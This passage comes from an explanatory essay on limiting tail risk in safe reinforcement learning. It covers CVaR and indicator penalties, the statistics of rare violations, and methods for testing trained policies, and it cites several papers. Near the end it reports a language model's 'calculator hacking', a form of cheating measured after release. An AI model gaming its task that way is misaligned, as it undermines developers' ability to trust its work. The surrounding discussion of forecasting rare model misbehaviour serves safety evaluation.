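reward − λ₁ × I[C ≥ a] − λ₂ × max(C − a, 0)

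Training updates λ₁ against the violation budget of 0.002 and λ₂ against the excess budget of 0.50. The zero-gap theorem requires at least one policy to be strictly within both budgets, and policy A is.

Sometimes one of the two limits is redundant. With a maximum cost of 1,000 dollars, the indicator budget of 0.002 allows an expected excess of up to 980 × 0.002 = 1.96 dollars, so the 50-cent limit is still needed. If the most expensive accident in the warehouse cost 270 dollars, the indicator budget would already keep the expected excess to at most 250 × 0.002 = 0.50 dollars, and the designer could drop the other limit. The indicator limit at the same threshold is redundant only if the excess budget is zero, because a tiny overshoot in every episode would violate the indicator limit while using almost none of the excess budget.

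A single multiplier can also enforce both limits. The designer divides each penalty by its budget, adds the results and requires the sum to average at most 1. Neither term can be negative, so each one averages at most 1 and both limits hold. However, this constraint also rules out some policies that meet both limits, such as one that uses 60% of each budget, because its terms add up to 1.2.

Jiang and colleagues use a fixed combination of this kind as their default penalty, although they designed it to limit mean cost. An episode within its limit has no penalty, and one that crosses the limit has a penalty of λ times its *whole* cost. With a limit of 12 dollars, a 13-dollar episode has a penalty of 13λ, which is 12λ for crossing the limit and λ for the dollar beyond it. The limit fixes how the two parts are weighted against each other, so a designer who wants a different balance needs separate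 weights.

The two limits can also use different thresholds. The owner could let damage exceed 20 dollars in at most 0.2% of episodes, as the contract requires, and measure severity only by the damage above 100 dollars, the level at which repairs start to require closing an aisle.

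## Training on the modified penalty

In the training code, switching between these penalties takes one line. Tabas and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much discounted reward and penalty is still to come from a given state. Each agent has its own actor and critic, and training repeats these steps tens of thousands of times:

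1. Run one episode. At every step, each agent acts on its own observations, and the simulator returns each agent's reward and a shared cost C.
2. Replace C with I[C ≥ a] − δ or max(C − a, 0) − δ. To limit the mean, leave C as it is.
3. For each step, add the rewards of the next few steps to the critic's prediction for the rest of the episode, and subtract what the critic had predicted at that step. Do the same for the penalties. The first result minus λ times the second is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected.
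4. Update the actors to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Update the critics to bring their predictions closer to the totals from step 3.
6. Add a small step size times the discounted sum of the penalties to λ, then keep λ between zero and its cap.

Only step 2 depends on the kind of limit. The penalty already includes −δ, so λ rises whenever the sum in step 6 is positive.

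The critic's design also matters, because λ keeps changing. Suppose a critic predicts 10 points of reward and a total penalty of 4 from a given state. With λ = 0.5 the adjusted reward is 8, and if λ rises to 0.6 it drops to 7.6. A critic that predicts only the adjusted reward keeps predicting 8 until it relearns. Tabas and colleagues use what they call a structured critic, which predicts the reward and the penalty separately and combines them using the current λ, so its prediction adjusts at once. They prove that, for a single constraint, this can reduce the mean squared prediction error by up to the variance of λ times the mean squared penalty.

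### Two agents and a shared limit

In Tabas and colleagues' test, two agents move on a plane. Each agent loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from its own landmark. The cost is the sum of the agents' four position coordinates, and a state is safe if this sum is at most zero. The landmarks' coordinates add up to more than zero, so at least one agent has to stop short of its landmark for the state to be safe.

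If we ignore motion and noise, we can work out how the plain cost penalty divides this burden. An agent that weights its squared distance by ξ does best by backing off λ/(2ξ) from its landmark in each coordinate. Suppose the landmarks' coordinates add up to 0.6, and the agents' weights are 1 and 0.5. Then λ = 0.2 meets the constraint, with the first agent backing off by 0.1 in each coordinate and the second by 0.2. The first loses 0.02 points of reward and the second 0.04, so the agent with the smaller weight loses more. Tabas and colleagues leave correcting such imbalances to future work.

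In the experiments, episodes lasted 25 steps and the discount factor was 0.99. The researchers ran each combination of penalty and critic five times.

In the first test, which lasted 40,000 episodes, training with the indicator penalty reached a safe policy sooner than training with the plain cost. With a and δ set to 0.1, the cost was allowed to reach 0.1 on at most 10% of steps. Using the structured critic gave safer policies throughout training with either penalty, and combining it with the indicator penalty worked best.

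This is an easy test for an indicator because training produces plenty of violations to learn from. A policy at the 10% limit violates the threshold on about 2.5 of the 25 steps in an average episode.

The second test ran for 80,000 episodes and limited the CVaR of the worst 10% of steps. The settings appear to have been a = 0.2 and δ = 0.005, which gives a ceiling of 0.2 + 0.005/0.1 = 0.25. The agents first learned to approach their landmarks, which took them outside the safe region, and then learned to back off. With the severity-weighted penalty, the upper bound on CVaR settled at its target.

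The plain cost penalty also produced a low CVaR here, but it was too cautious and earned less reward. One reason is that it requires a mean cost of at most zero, while the severity-weighted penalty ignores every cost up to a. A policy that costs 0.15 at every step exceeds the first limit but not the second. This result is consistent with the warning that mean cost can hide tail risk, because a mean limit can be too strict when costs vary little and too loose when they vary a lot.

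Tabas and colleagues also measured how far the upper bound was from the actual CVaR at the end of training:

| Penalty | Single-number critic | Structured critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost | 18.3% | 11.8% |
| Severity-weighted | 7.6% | 3.7% |

These errors measure how well the threshold a matched each policy's VaR, not which policies are safer. The policies trained with the plain penalty had lower costs, so a was probably too high for them. Adjusting a would have tightened the bound in all four cases.

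### Gradients of a step-shaped penalty

The indicator is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. With a threshold of 25 dollars, slowing the robot slightly might reduce the damage from 27 dollars to 26, but the penalty would stay at 1. Whether this matters depends on how the training method computes the direction of each policy update.

Some methods differentiate through the simulator. They calculate how a small change to the policy changes the action, how the action changes the cost, and how the cost changes the penalty, then multiply the three slopes. The indicator's slope is zero at every cost except the threshold, so the product is zero even if the change would make violations less likely. The excess max(C − a, 0) has a slope of 1 above the threshold, so these methods can use it to determine which way to change the policy.

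Step 4 of Tabas and colleagues' algorithm never differentiates the penalty. It uses a score-function policy gradient, which relies on the identity

gradient of E[penalty] = E[penalty × gradient of log π]

where π is the probability that the policy assigned to the actions it took. Only the policy's own probabilities need to be smooth. The penalty enters as a number, so it can jump.

For example, suppose the robot drives fast with probability θ and slowly otherwise. Driving fast causes a violation 2% of the time, and driving slowly never does. The violation probability is 0.02θ, so its slope in θ is 0.02. At θ = 0.5, an average batch of 100 episodes contains one violation, at high speed. The gradient of log π for that episode is 1/θ = 2, and the other 99 episodes contribute zero because their penalty is zero. The average is 2/100 = 0.02, which is the correct slope. PPO also uses policy probabilities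 this way, so a designer can give it an unsmoothed indicator.

Methods that do need a slope can replace the step with an S-shaped curve such as

1 / (1 + e^(−(C − a)/w))

where w sets the width of the transition. With a = 25 and w = 2, the penalty is 0.27 at 23 dollars, 0.5 at 25 dollars and 0.73 at 27 dollars. Its average is no longer the violation probability. Policy B breaks a 25-dollar crate in 20% of episodes, but its average penalty is only 0.1. Every violation has a penalty of at least 0.5, so the true probability can be up to twice the average, and a designer who wants to keep the original guarantee has to halve the budget.

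The curve also penalises safe outcomes near the threshold. A policy that always costs 20 dollars never violates the limit, but its average penalty is 0.076, which exceeds a 1% budget. Far above the threshold, the curve is flat again, so training has no slope to follow to reduce the damage from a toppled shelf. A smaller w makes the curve more accurate, but fewer episodes then fall where the slope is useful.

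Measuring the excess from a lower threshold, as described earlier, also provides a slope. The excess over a − w, divided by w, reaches 1 at a and keeps rising, so it limits the violation probability without halving the budget and still has a slope for large violations.

### When violations become rare

Even when the gradient formula is correct, a batch of episodes may contain too few violations to estimate it. If the true violation probability is p and a batch has N independent episodes, the measured share of violating episodes has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance,

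(1 − p)/(pN) ≈ 1/(pN)

The square root of this is the typical error as a fraction of p. The table shows what happens with N = 100.

| | p = 0.02 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 2 | 0.1 |
| Relative variance | about 0.5 | about 10 |
| Typical error | about 70% of p | about 316% of p |
| Probability of no violations | 13% | 90% |

Reducing the typical error to 10% of p would take about 5,000 episodes for p = 0.02 and 100,000 for p = 0.001.

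Suppose the budget is also 0.001, so the policy is exactly at its limit and λ should stay where it is. About 90% of batches contain no violations, and each of these lowers λ by 0.001 times the step size. A batch with one violation has a measured share of 0.01 and raises λ by 0.009 times the step size. λ therefore drifts down for several batches and then jumps. A smaller step size makes these swings smaller, but λ then reacts more slowly when the policy becomes dangerous.

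The policy update has the same problem, because a batch without violations provides no new evidence through the penalty about which actions are dangerous. The critic can retain some of what it learned from earlier batches, but earlier policies generated those batches.

For CVaR, the relative variance scales as 1/(qN), because only the worst share q of episodes enters the estimate. With N = 100, the worst 2% is two episodes. The worst 0.1% is a tenth of an episode, so the estimated CVaR is the cost of the worst episode. CVaR has an advantage over the indicator because q stays fixed as the policy improves, while p shrinks.

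However, this advantage depends on moving the threshold with the policy's VaR. With a fixed threshold *a*, as in Tabas and colleagues' penalty, only episodes that cost more than *a* contribute, so the excess is as sparse as the indicator. It is also noisier, because the sizes of the violations vary. If the robot's costs follow the earlier list of a hundred episodes and the threshold is 12 dollars, estimates from a new batch of 100 episodes have a typical error of 30% for the violation probability and 52% for the expected excess.

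*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* compares how these estimates scale, but notes that the results assume the policy's distance from its limit stays proportional to the quantity being estimated. This assumption is needed because a constrained method must estimate that distance, and the relative error of the distance becomes infinite at the limit, whichever estimate the method uses.

### Learning from the mean and variance

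The same paper proposes a method called Canary, which estimates the mean and variance of an episode's total cost and applies Cantelli's inequality. The inequality keeps the violation probability to at most δ if the mean is below a and

(1/δ − 1) × variance ≤ (a − mean)²

For δ = 0.02, the factor on the left is 49, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold.

Every episode with a non-zero cost helps to estimate these two quantities. The paper shows that the relative variance of the estimates scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of such episodes and N is the number of episodes in the batch. When nearly every episode has some cost, a batch of 100 provides about 100 useful episodes, even if violations are very rare.

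The variance is harder to train on than the mean because the squared total isn't a sum of separate step costs. Canary therefore adds the running total to the state. If the robot has done $10 of damage and does $5 more, the squared total rises from 100 to 225. The increase of 125 is 5² + 2 × 10 × 5, which depends only on the new cost and the running total, so the method can assign it to that step.

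Canary has no multiplier. Like CPO, it searches for the highest-reward policy that meets the constraints and stays close to the current one. If no nearby policy can bring the mean below a, it reduces the mean as far as possible. If only the variance condition cannot be met, it gets as close to meeting it as possible while keeping the mean below a.

#### Three tasks with a 2% target

The September 2026 version of the paper tests Canary on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each and a target violation probability of 0.02. In EcoAnt, a robot walks, and the cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. IcyLake is a four-by-four grid where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. The indicator baseline is a version of CPO that limits the probability of a violation, while CVaR-CPO limits CVaR. The figures are averages over the second half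 of training.

| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability, indicator | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Violation probability, CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Violation probability, Canary | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Reward, indicator | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Reward, CVaR-CPO | 123 | 6.4 | 0.93 |
| Reward, Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

The indicator baseline missed the target on every task, while Canary met it on average in all three. Canary kept the violation probability within 0.02 in all 30 EcoAnt runs and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. It also earned 60% less reward than the indicator baseline on EcoAnt, 67% less on PointGoal and 30% less on IcyLake.

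Its advantage over CVaR-CPO was less consistent. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in the same share of runs and had a higher average reward, though rewards varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

Some of Canary's safety comes from enforcing a stricter constraint than the target. In another IcyLake experiment, its violation probability settled at a quarter to a half of each target. The main comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a steadier estimate from that of a stricter constraint. A designer could also give the indicator a stricter target and see whether it then stays below 2%.

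On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of the 60 runs settled at a point that met Canary's variance condition. Most still had a violation probability below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality allows for far worse distributions than these policies produced. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs met the condition.

#### What the guarantee assumes

A policy that meets the condition has a violation probability of at most δ for any cost distribution. This guarantee requires the true mean and variance, but only estimates are available during training.

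The paper also proves a limit on how much a single update can violate the condition. The proof assumes that costs are bounded, that the update solves its constrained problem, and that the estimated costs and advantages have no error. The limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)² as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The experiments didn't discount costs, so γ was 1 and the limit was infinite.

Canary's steadier estimates also depend on frequent non-zero costs. Under policy C, f is 0.005, so 61% of 100-episode batches contain no toppled shelf. In those batches, the measured mean and variance are both zero, the policy appears to meet the condition perfectly, and Canary provides no more information than an indicator would.

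Frequent costs don't guarantee a reliable variance estimate if rare costs are much larger. Suppose the robot does one dollar of damage in most episodes but topples a 1,000-dollar shelf in 0.5% of them. Then f is 1, but with N = 100, 61% of batches have zero variance. The relative variance of the average squared cost is about 2, the same as for an indicator with p = 0.005. The paper's scaling result assumes that the relative spread of squared costs stays bounded as violations become rarer, which excludes this case. That assumption is reasonable for battery use, which adds up gradually, but not for a robot whose ordinary scrapes can't be used to estimate the risk of toppling a shelf.

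### Safer policies and scarcer violations

If harmful outcomes are rare and have no milder warning signs, training needs to include more violations. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the method's estimate of danger becomes less accurate, which can make the next policy less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

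They estimate the danger of a state as the mean of γᴺ, where N is now the number of steps, rather than episodes, until the first violation. A run that never violates the constraint contributes zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives a danger of 0.90, and one in 500 steps gives 0.007.

The theory gives an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate, and the bound grows with the mean and variance of N. It also shows that, under certain conditions, the variance of N is at least as large for a safer policy. For example, suppose the robot follows a random walk that starts 10 steps from a hazard, moving one step towards it with probability 0.75 and one step away otherwise. It reaches the hazard after 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the probability of moving closer falls to 0.6, the average rises to 50 steps and the standard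 deviation to about 35.

The proof's conditions exclude the safest policies. The proof assumes that, from any state where a violation is possible, the policy reaches a violation after a finite average number of steps. It also assumes that the policy is at least as likely to move towards a violation as not. A robot that might avoid the hazard forever satisfies neither assumption. A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, and part of this bound stays the same however many runs the estimate uses.

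I think the conclusion still holds in simple cases. Suppose every step has the same small probability of a violation, and we estimate the mean of γᴺ from 100 runs with γ = 0.99. The typical relative error is about 22% if that probability is 0.001 and about 71% if it is 0.0001. When violations become ten times rarer, the relative variance rises about tenfold, as it does for the indicator.

Yang and colleagues respond by training a second policy, called the dual policy, to violate the constraint as often as possible. ("Dual" here refers to the second policy, not to λ.) When more than 95% of the states in recent data look safe, this policy starts collecting half of the samples. The total number of samples is the same as for the baseline methods.

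The second policy visits different states, so the method must correct for this before using its data. It multiplies each sample's weight by the probability that the main policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability under the second policy. This ratio can shrink quickly. If the main policy is half as likely as the second to take each of ten actions, the ratio is 1/1,024 and the sample contributes almost nothing. The method therefore limits how far the two policies can differ. The correction is approximate because the method calculates each weight from the single run that reached the state, although other runs could have reached it too.

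On Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues report the fewest violations among the methods they compared, with rewards equal to or close to the best. The approach suits a simulator, where a collision does no harm, but on a real robot it would mean deliberately causing the accidents that training is supposed to prevent.

A primal-dual method with a positive budget works against a goal of zero violations, because it lowers λ when violations fall below the budget, which lets some of them return. If the constraint is binding and training settles at an indicator budget of 2%, a batch of 100 episodes still contains two violations on average. At a budget of 0.01%, there is an average of one violation per hundred batches.

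## Checking the tail of a trained policy

Rare violations make a policy hard to test as well as train, but testing has the advantage that the designer can freeze the policy and run as many independent episodes as time allows. During training, as Chemingui and colleagues point out, every update shifts the cost distribution, and correlated runs provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

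### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a frozen policy violates its threshold with probability p, and we run it for N independent episodes. The probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ᴺ. If the test comes out clean, we can reject every value of p that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

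A test of 100 episodes with no violations therefore rules out only violation probabilities above about 3%. Policy C, which topples a shelf in 0.5% of episodes, has no violations in about 61% of such tests, and its measured mean cost, violation rate and expected excess are then all zero. In another 30% of tests, exactly one shelf falls and the measured mean is 10 dollars, twice the true value. The measured mean can never equal the true mean of 5 dollars in a test of this size, because it is always a multiple of 10 dollars.

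Confirming a 1% budget takes about 300 clean episodes, a 0.2% budget about 1,500 and a 0.01% budget about 30,000.

A test that allows no violations also often rejects good policies. With a budget of 0.2%, a policy that violates the threshold in only 0.1% of episodes gets through 1,500 episodes without a violation just 22% of the time. A longer test can allow a few violations. With 10,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound stays below 0.2% for up to 12 violations, and the same policy passes about 79% of the time. The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because running more until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

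Zero is also a poor estimate of the violation rate after a test with no violations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add half a violation to the count and one to the number of trials, mainly to keep ratios between rates finite. For 100 clean episodes this gives about 0.5%, which happens to be policy C's true rate. This is only an estimate, and the upper bound is still 3%.

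### Why severity is harder to measure

A test without damage limits severity only if the designer knows the largest possible cost. If the robot can do at most 1,000 dollars of damage, 100 episodes without damage are still consistent with a mean cost of up to 30 dollars (3% of 1,000). That is three times the robot's 10-dollar mean budget, so the test doesn't confirm the ordinary constraint either. The designer would need about 5,900 episodes without damage to confirm that the expected excess over a 20-dollar threshold is at most 50 cents. If the maximum cost is unknown, no number of episodes is enough, because an outcome too rare to appear in the test could be arbitrarily expensive.

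When a test does contain violations, the result can depend heavily on a few episodes. In the robot's list of a hundred episodes, the CVaR at q = 0.1 is 30 dollars, and a third of that comes from the single 100-dollar episode. A new test of 100 episodes drawn with replacement from the same list would miss that episode 37% of the time, and its CVaR would then usually be a little over 20 dollars.

The usual error bars don't handle this well. The robot's measured excess over 20 dollars is 1.17 dollars per episode, with a standard error of 0.82 dollars. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.5 to 2.8 dollars, although an excess can't be negative. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws episodes from the test results many times and measures how much the estimate varies. But the bootstrap can't draw a cost larger than the largest one in the test. If no test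 episode went over 20 dollars, no redrawn episode will either, and the interval runs from zero to zero.

How slowly the average cost converges depends on how quickly the tail thins out. In a heavy tail, P(C > x) falls roughly as a power of x, such as 1/x^1.4. When that exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite and the average converges much more slowly than usual. Halving the typical error normally takes four times as many episodes, but with an exponent of 1.4 it takes about eleven times as many. A real robot's damage has some maximum, so its variance is finite, but the average still converges about as slowly when a test has too few episodes to get near that maximum.

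A learned model of the cost distribution has the same problem. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train a network to predict the quantiles of future cost and compute CVaR from its predictions. They prove that the error in CVaR is at most the network's root-mean-square quantile error divided by √q, where q is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% makes this bound ten times looser, even if the network's overall error stays the same.

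### The trouble with a normal curve

A designer who can't run a longer test might fit a curve to all the costs and estimate the violation probability from its tail. The obvious choice, a normal curve, can greatly underestimate that probability. In the earlier example from *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the walking robot broke its limit about two million times as often as a normal curve predicts. On the same paper's navigation task, the limit was typically 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a normal curve predicts a violation probability of a few in ten million. The actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

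The fit is inaccurate because the mean and standard deviation determine the whole normal curve, including parts of the tail where the test has no episodes. It can overstate or understate the CVaR. Policy C has a mean of 5 dollars and a standard deviation of about 71. A normal curve with those values puts the CVaR for the worst tenth of episodes at 129 dollars, when the true figure is 50. For the worst 0.5%, it gives 209 dollars instead of 1,000. A designer who checked the fit against the worst tenth would therefore conclude that it was cautious, even though it understates the CVaR for the worst 0.5% by a factor of almost five.

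### Extrapolating from the worst outcomes seen

Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Methods based on it fit a curve of the right type to only the worst outcomes in the test, then extend the curve to outcomes too rare to have appeared in the test.

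The choice of type matters enormously. The robot's ten worst episodes exceed 12 dollars by an average of 18 dollars. If we assume that the tail is exponential, which is one of the types, the probability of a cost above 300 dollars is

0.1 × e^(−(300 − 12)/18)

or about one in 90 million. If we instead fit a power law to the same ten episodes, the exponent comes out at about 1.4 and the probability is

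0.1 × (12/300)^1.4

or about one in 900. Ten data points can't settle which assumption is right, and the two answers differ by a factor of about 100,000.

The most developed use of this idea in AI safety is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which aims to predict misbehaviour among tens of thousands of queries after testing a few hundred. A single response shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, so the paper measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to that query shows the behaviour. A query that has never produced a dangerous answer might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, while for a slightly different query it might be one in a thousand.

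Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line. With 1,000 test queries, it might give the score that only one query in 100,000 reaches.

The straight line assumes that the scores have an exponential-type tail (called the Gumbel type in extreme value theory) and that the test is large enough to have reached that tail. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model.

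Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared their method with a normal curve fitted to all the scores. When they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

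The gap between the two methods was much wider for forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability. The typical error was a factor of about 6 or 7 with the extreme-value fit and 2,000 to 11,000 with the normal curve. I think this is good evidence for fitting the tail separately, but weaker evidence for trusting any single forecast, because Jones and colleagues note that a fit to ten values depends heavily on which queries were in the test. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, while a widely used model can receive billions of queries.

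### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A tester can also learn more from a test by running more of the episodes that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for their extra share. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the robot topples shelves only in layouts with a tall shelf at a corner. These make up 1% of layouts, and the robot topples the shelf in half of them, so the overall rate is 0.5%. A tester who didn't know these rates but suspected the corners could use such layouts for half of a 100-episode test. About 25 shelves would fall. Corner layouts are 50 times as common in the test as in the warehouse, so each corner episode counts as 1/50 of an episode, and the estimate is 25/50 divided by 100, or 0.5%. The estimate's typical error is about 14% of the true value, compared with 141% for an ordinary test of the same length.

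In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models that solve school maths problems. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million ordinary runs. But the failures clustered. For one model and one problem template, 82% of them came from problems where a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method finds such patterns automatically and samples more of the problems that fit them, which cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It also distinguished models that ordinary scores could not, such as two that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same template but had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

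The search has to find some failures before it can look for similar ones, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem where they had seen too few failures. The method is therefore least useful for a policy that has never failed. It also does little to find failures in unexpected places. In the robot's test, only 50 episodes used ordinary layouts, so the tester is less likely to notice a rare fault in those layouts than with an ordinary test.

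*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the lack of failures by altering the model to give harmful answers more readily, sampling from this unsafe version, and reweighting the results to match the original. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each probability is for a single query, so a designer would still have to average them over the queries that users send.

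A third approach moves towards the tail in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and changes them slightly to get a new batch that is at least as extreme. If every stage keeps the top tenth, prompts that remain after three stages are in the top thousandth. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. This works because length increases gradually. Policy C's costs are either 0 or 1,000 dollars, so there are no intermediate costs for the method to select on.

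The results of all these methods depend on the distribution of test cases. Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, find that their estimated probabilities change substantially with the distribution, and warn against treating them as rates in real use. Testing a robot on random layouts has the same limitation if real warehouses are more cluttered.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured at 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated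 and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and a larger sample would not have fixed those errors.

For GPT-5.4, their forecasts also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for the behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour.

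### Measured tails in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming ran the broadest test so far of whether trained policies have safe tails. They used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, froze each policy after training and ran it for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They called a policy tail-safe if the mean cost of its ten highest-cost episodes, which is its CVaR at q = 0.1, was at most 25.

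They started with five standard algorithms that aim to limit mean cost. These are the results on PointGoal1, where a robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas:

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

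Only CPO met the mean budget, but it hardly did the task. Its worst tenth also had a higher cost than the worst tenths of three algorithms whose mean costs were more than twice CPO's. On two harder navigation tasks, the average cost in the worst tenth was between 246 and 455. Across all nine combinations of algorithm and task, it was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, the range mentioned earlier.

In eight of those nine combinations, the algorithm also broke the mean limit it was given, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a mean limit holds. Only CPO on PointGoal1 produced a policy in this test that was safe on average but unsafe in its tail.

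#### Stricter constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint:

- A network predicts which states lead to danger. The policy pursues reward in states that look safe and tries only to reduce danger elsewhere.
- The state includes the share of the budget that remains, and once it runs out, a penalty replaces the reward.
- The multiplier λ responds to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
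- A network predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state and action, and the policy pays for the upper part of it.

None of the approaches worked. On PointGoal1, heavier penalties pushed the reward towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The last two approaches, repeated on PointButton1, gave a reward near zero and a CVaR between 200 and 420.

The policies earned little reward and were still unsafe, which is odd because the hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stopped outside them would incur no further cost. This suggests that training failed to find easy safe behaviour, although the tasks may well also force a trade-off between reward and safety.

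The third approach computes the CVaR from only the last ten episodes, so the worst tenth is a single episode. Under policy C, that estimate would be zero about 95% of the time and 1,000 dollars otherwise. Each setting also had only one training run, so the evidence for failure comes from the consistency across 38 runs rather than any single run.

Tail risk can sometimes be controlled in navigation tasks. In the Canary experiments, both Canary and CVaR-CPO usually kept violations within 2% of episodes on a version of PointGoal, but the cost limit there was 100 instead of 25. Both also earned less than a tenth of the reward of an algorithm that ignored the cost, which broke the limit in about half of its episodes.

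#### Safe tails on locomotion

On four tasks where a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming did find safe tails. Their method, OQ-SAC, explores optimistically and penalises the average of the highest quarter of predicted costs, with a λ set by hand for each task. All its runs on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper were tail-safe, as were four of the five on Walker2d. The fifth had a CVaR of 28.3.

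Penalising the tail turned out to be unnecessary, as a variant that penalised mean cost was also tail-safe in every run on the two tasks where it was tested. On Hopper, this variant earned an average reward of 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two. Lowering the mean-cost target could also work. On Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both produced a tail-safe policy with a target of 5. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian did so with a target of 10, while PPO-Lagrangian failed with every target tested.

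The bound CVaR ≤ mean/q explains much of this. At q = 0.1, any policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 has a CVaR of at most 25. OQ-SAC's average costs on the four tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4, which are low enough to guarantee a safe tail whichever statistic the method penalised.

WCSAC, the earlier method that gets CVaR from a normal curve, was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but averaged a CVaR of 180 on Hopper. The Hopper failure is consistent with the warning about normal curves, but it could also be because Tetteh and Fleming used the same fixed λ on every task.

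#### How far the results generalise

Most results come from three training runs, and the baselines can vary a great deal. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah, while Keswani and colleagues report 7.2 for the same algorithm with the same budget on what appears to be the same task. The reward in Tetteh and Fleming's runs averaged 3,255 with a standard deviation of 2,757, so at least one run must have gone very differently from the others. I would therefore not read much into how far OQ-SAC beats its baselines.

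The number of test episodes also matters. OQ-SAC's CVaR of zero on HalfCheetah comes from 100 episodes per policy, all without violations. That result is still compatible with a violation probability of 3%, and an episode can cost up to 1,000, so the CVaR could be almost 300 based on the test alone. Judging from the task rather than the test, I doubt it is that high, because a robot that has learned to stay under a speed limit is unlikely to break it for a whole episode.

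The study's biggest limitation is that all the tasks with a safe tail were locomotion tasks and all the tasks without one were navigation tasks. The two groups differ in many ways, including where the costs come from and how much the layout changes between episodes, and the study can't show which difference matters.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when safe, high-reward episodes are common. On Walker2d, 99.5% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, and half of those earned at least 2,962. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming describe this link as an association, not a condition for success. It holds partly by definition, because a CVaR of at most 25 for the worst tenth requires at least nine in ten episodes to be safe.

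#### Fewer violations, worse violations

To look for a cause within one type of task, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each setting:

| Hazards | Reward | Safe episodes | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
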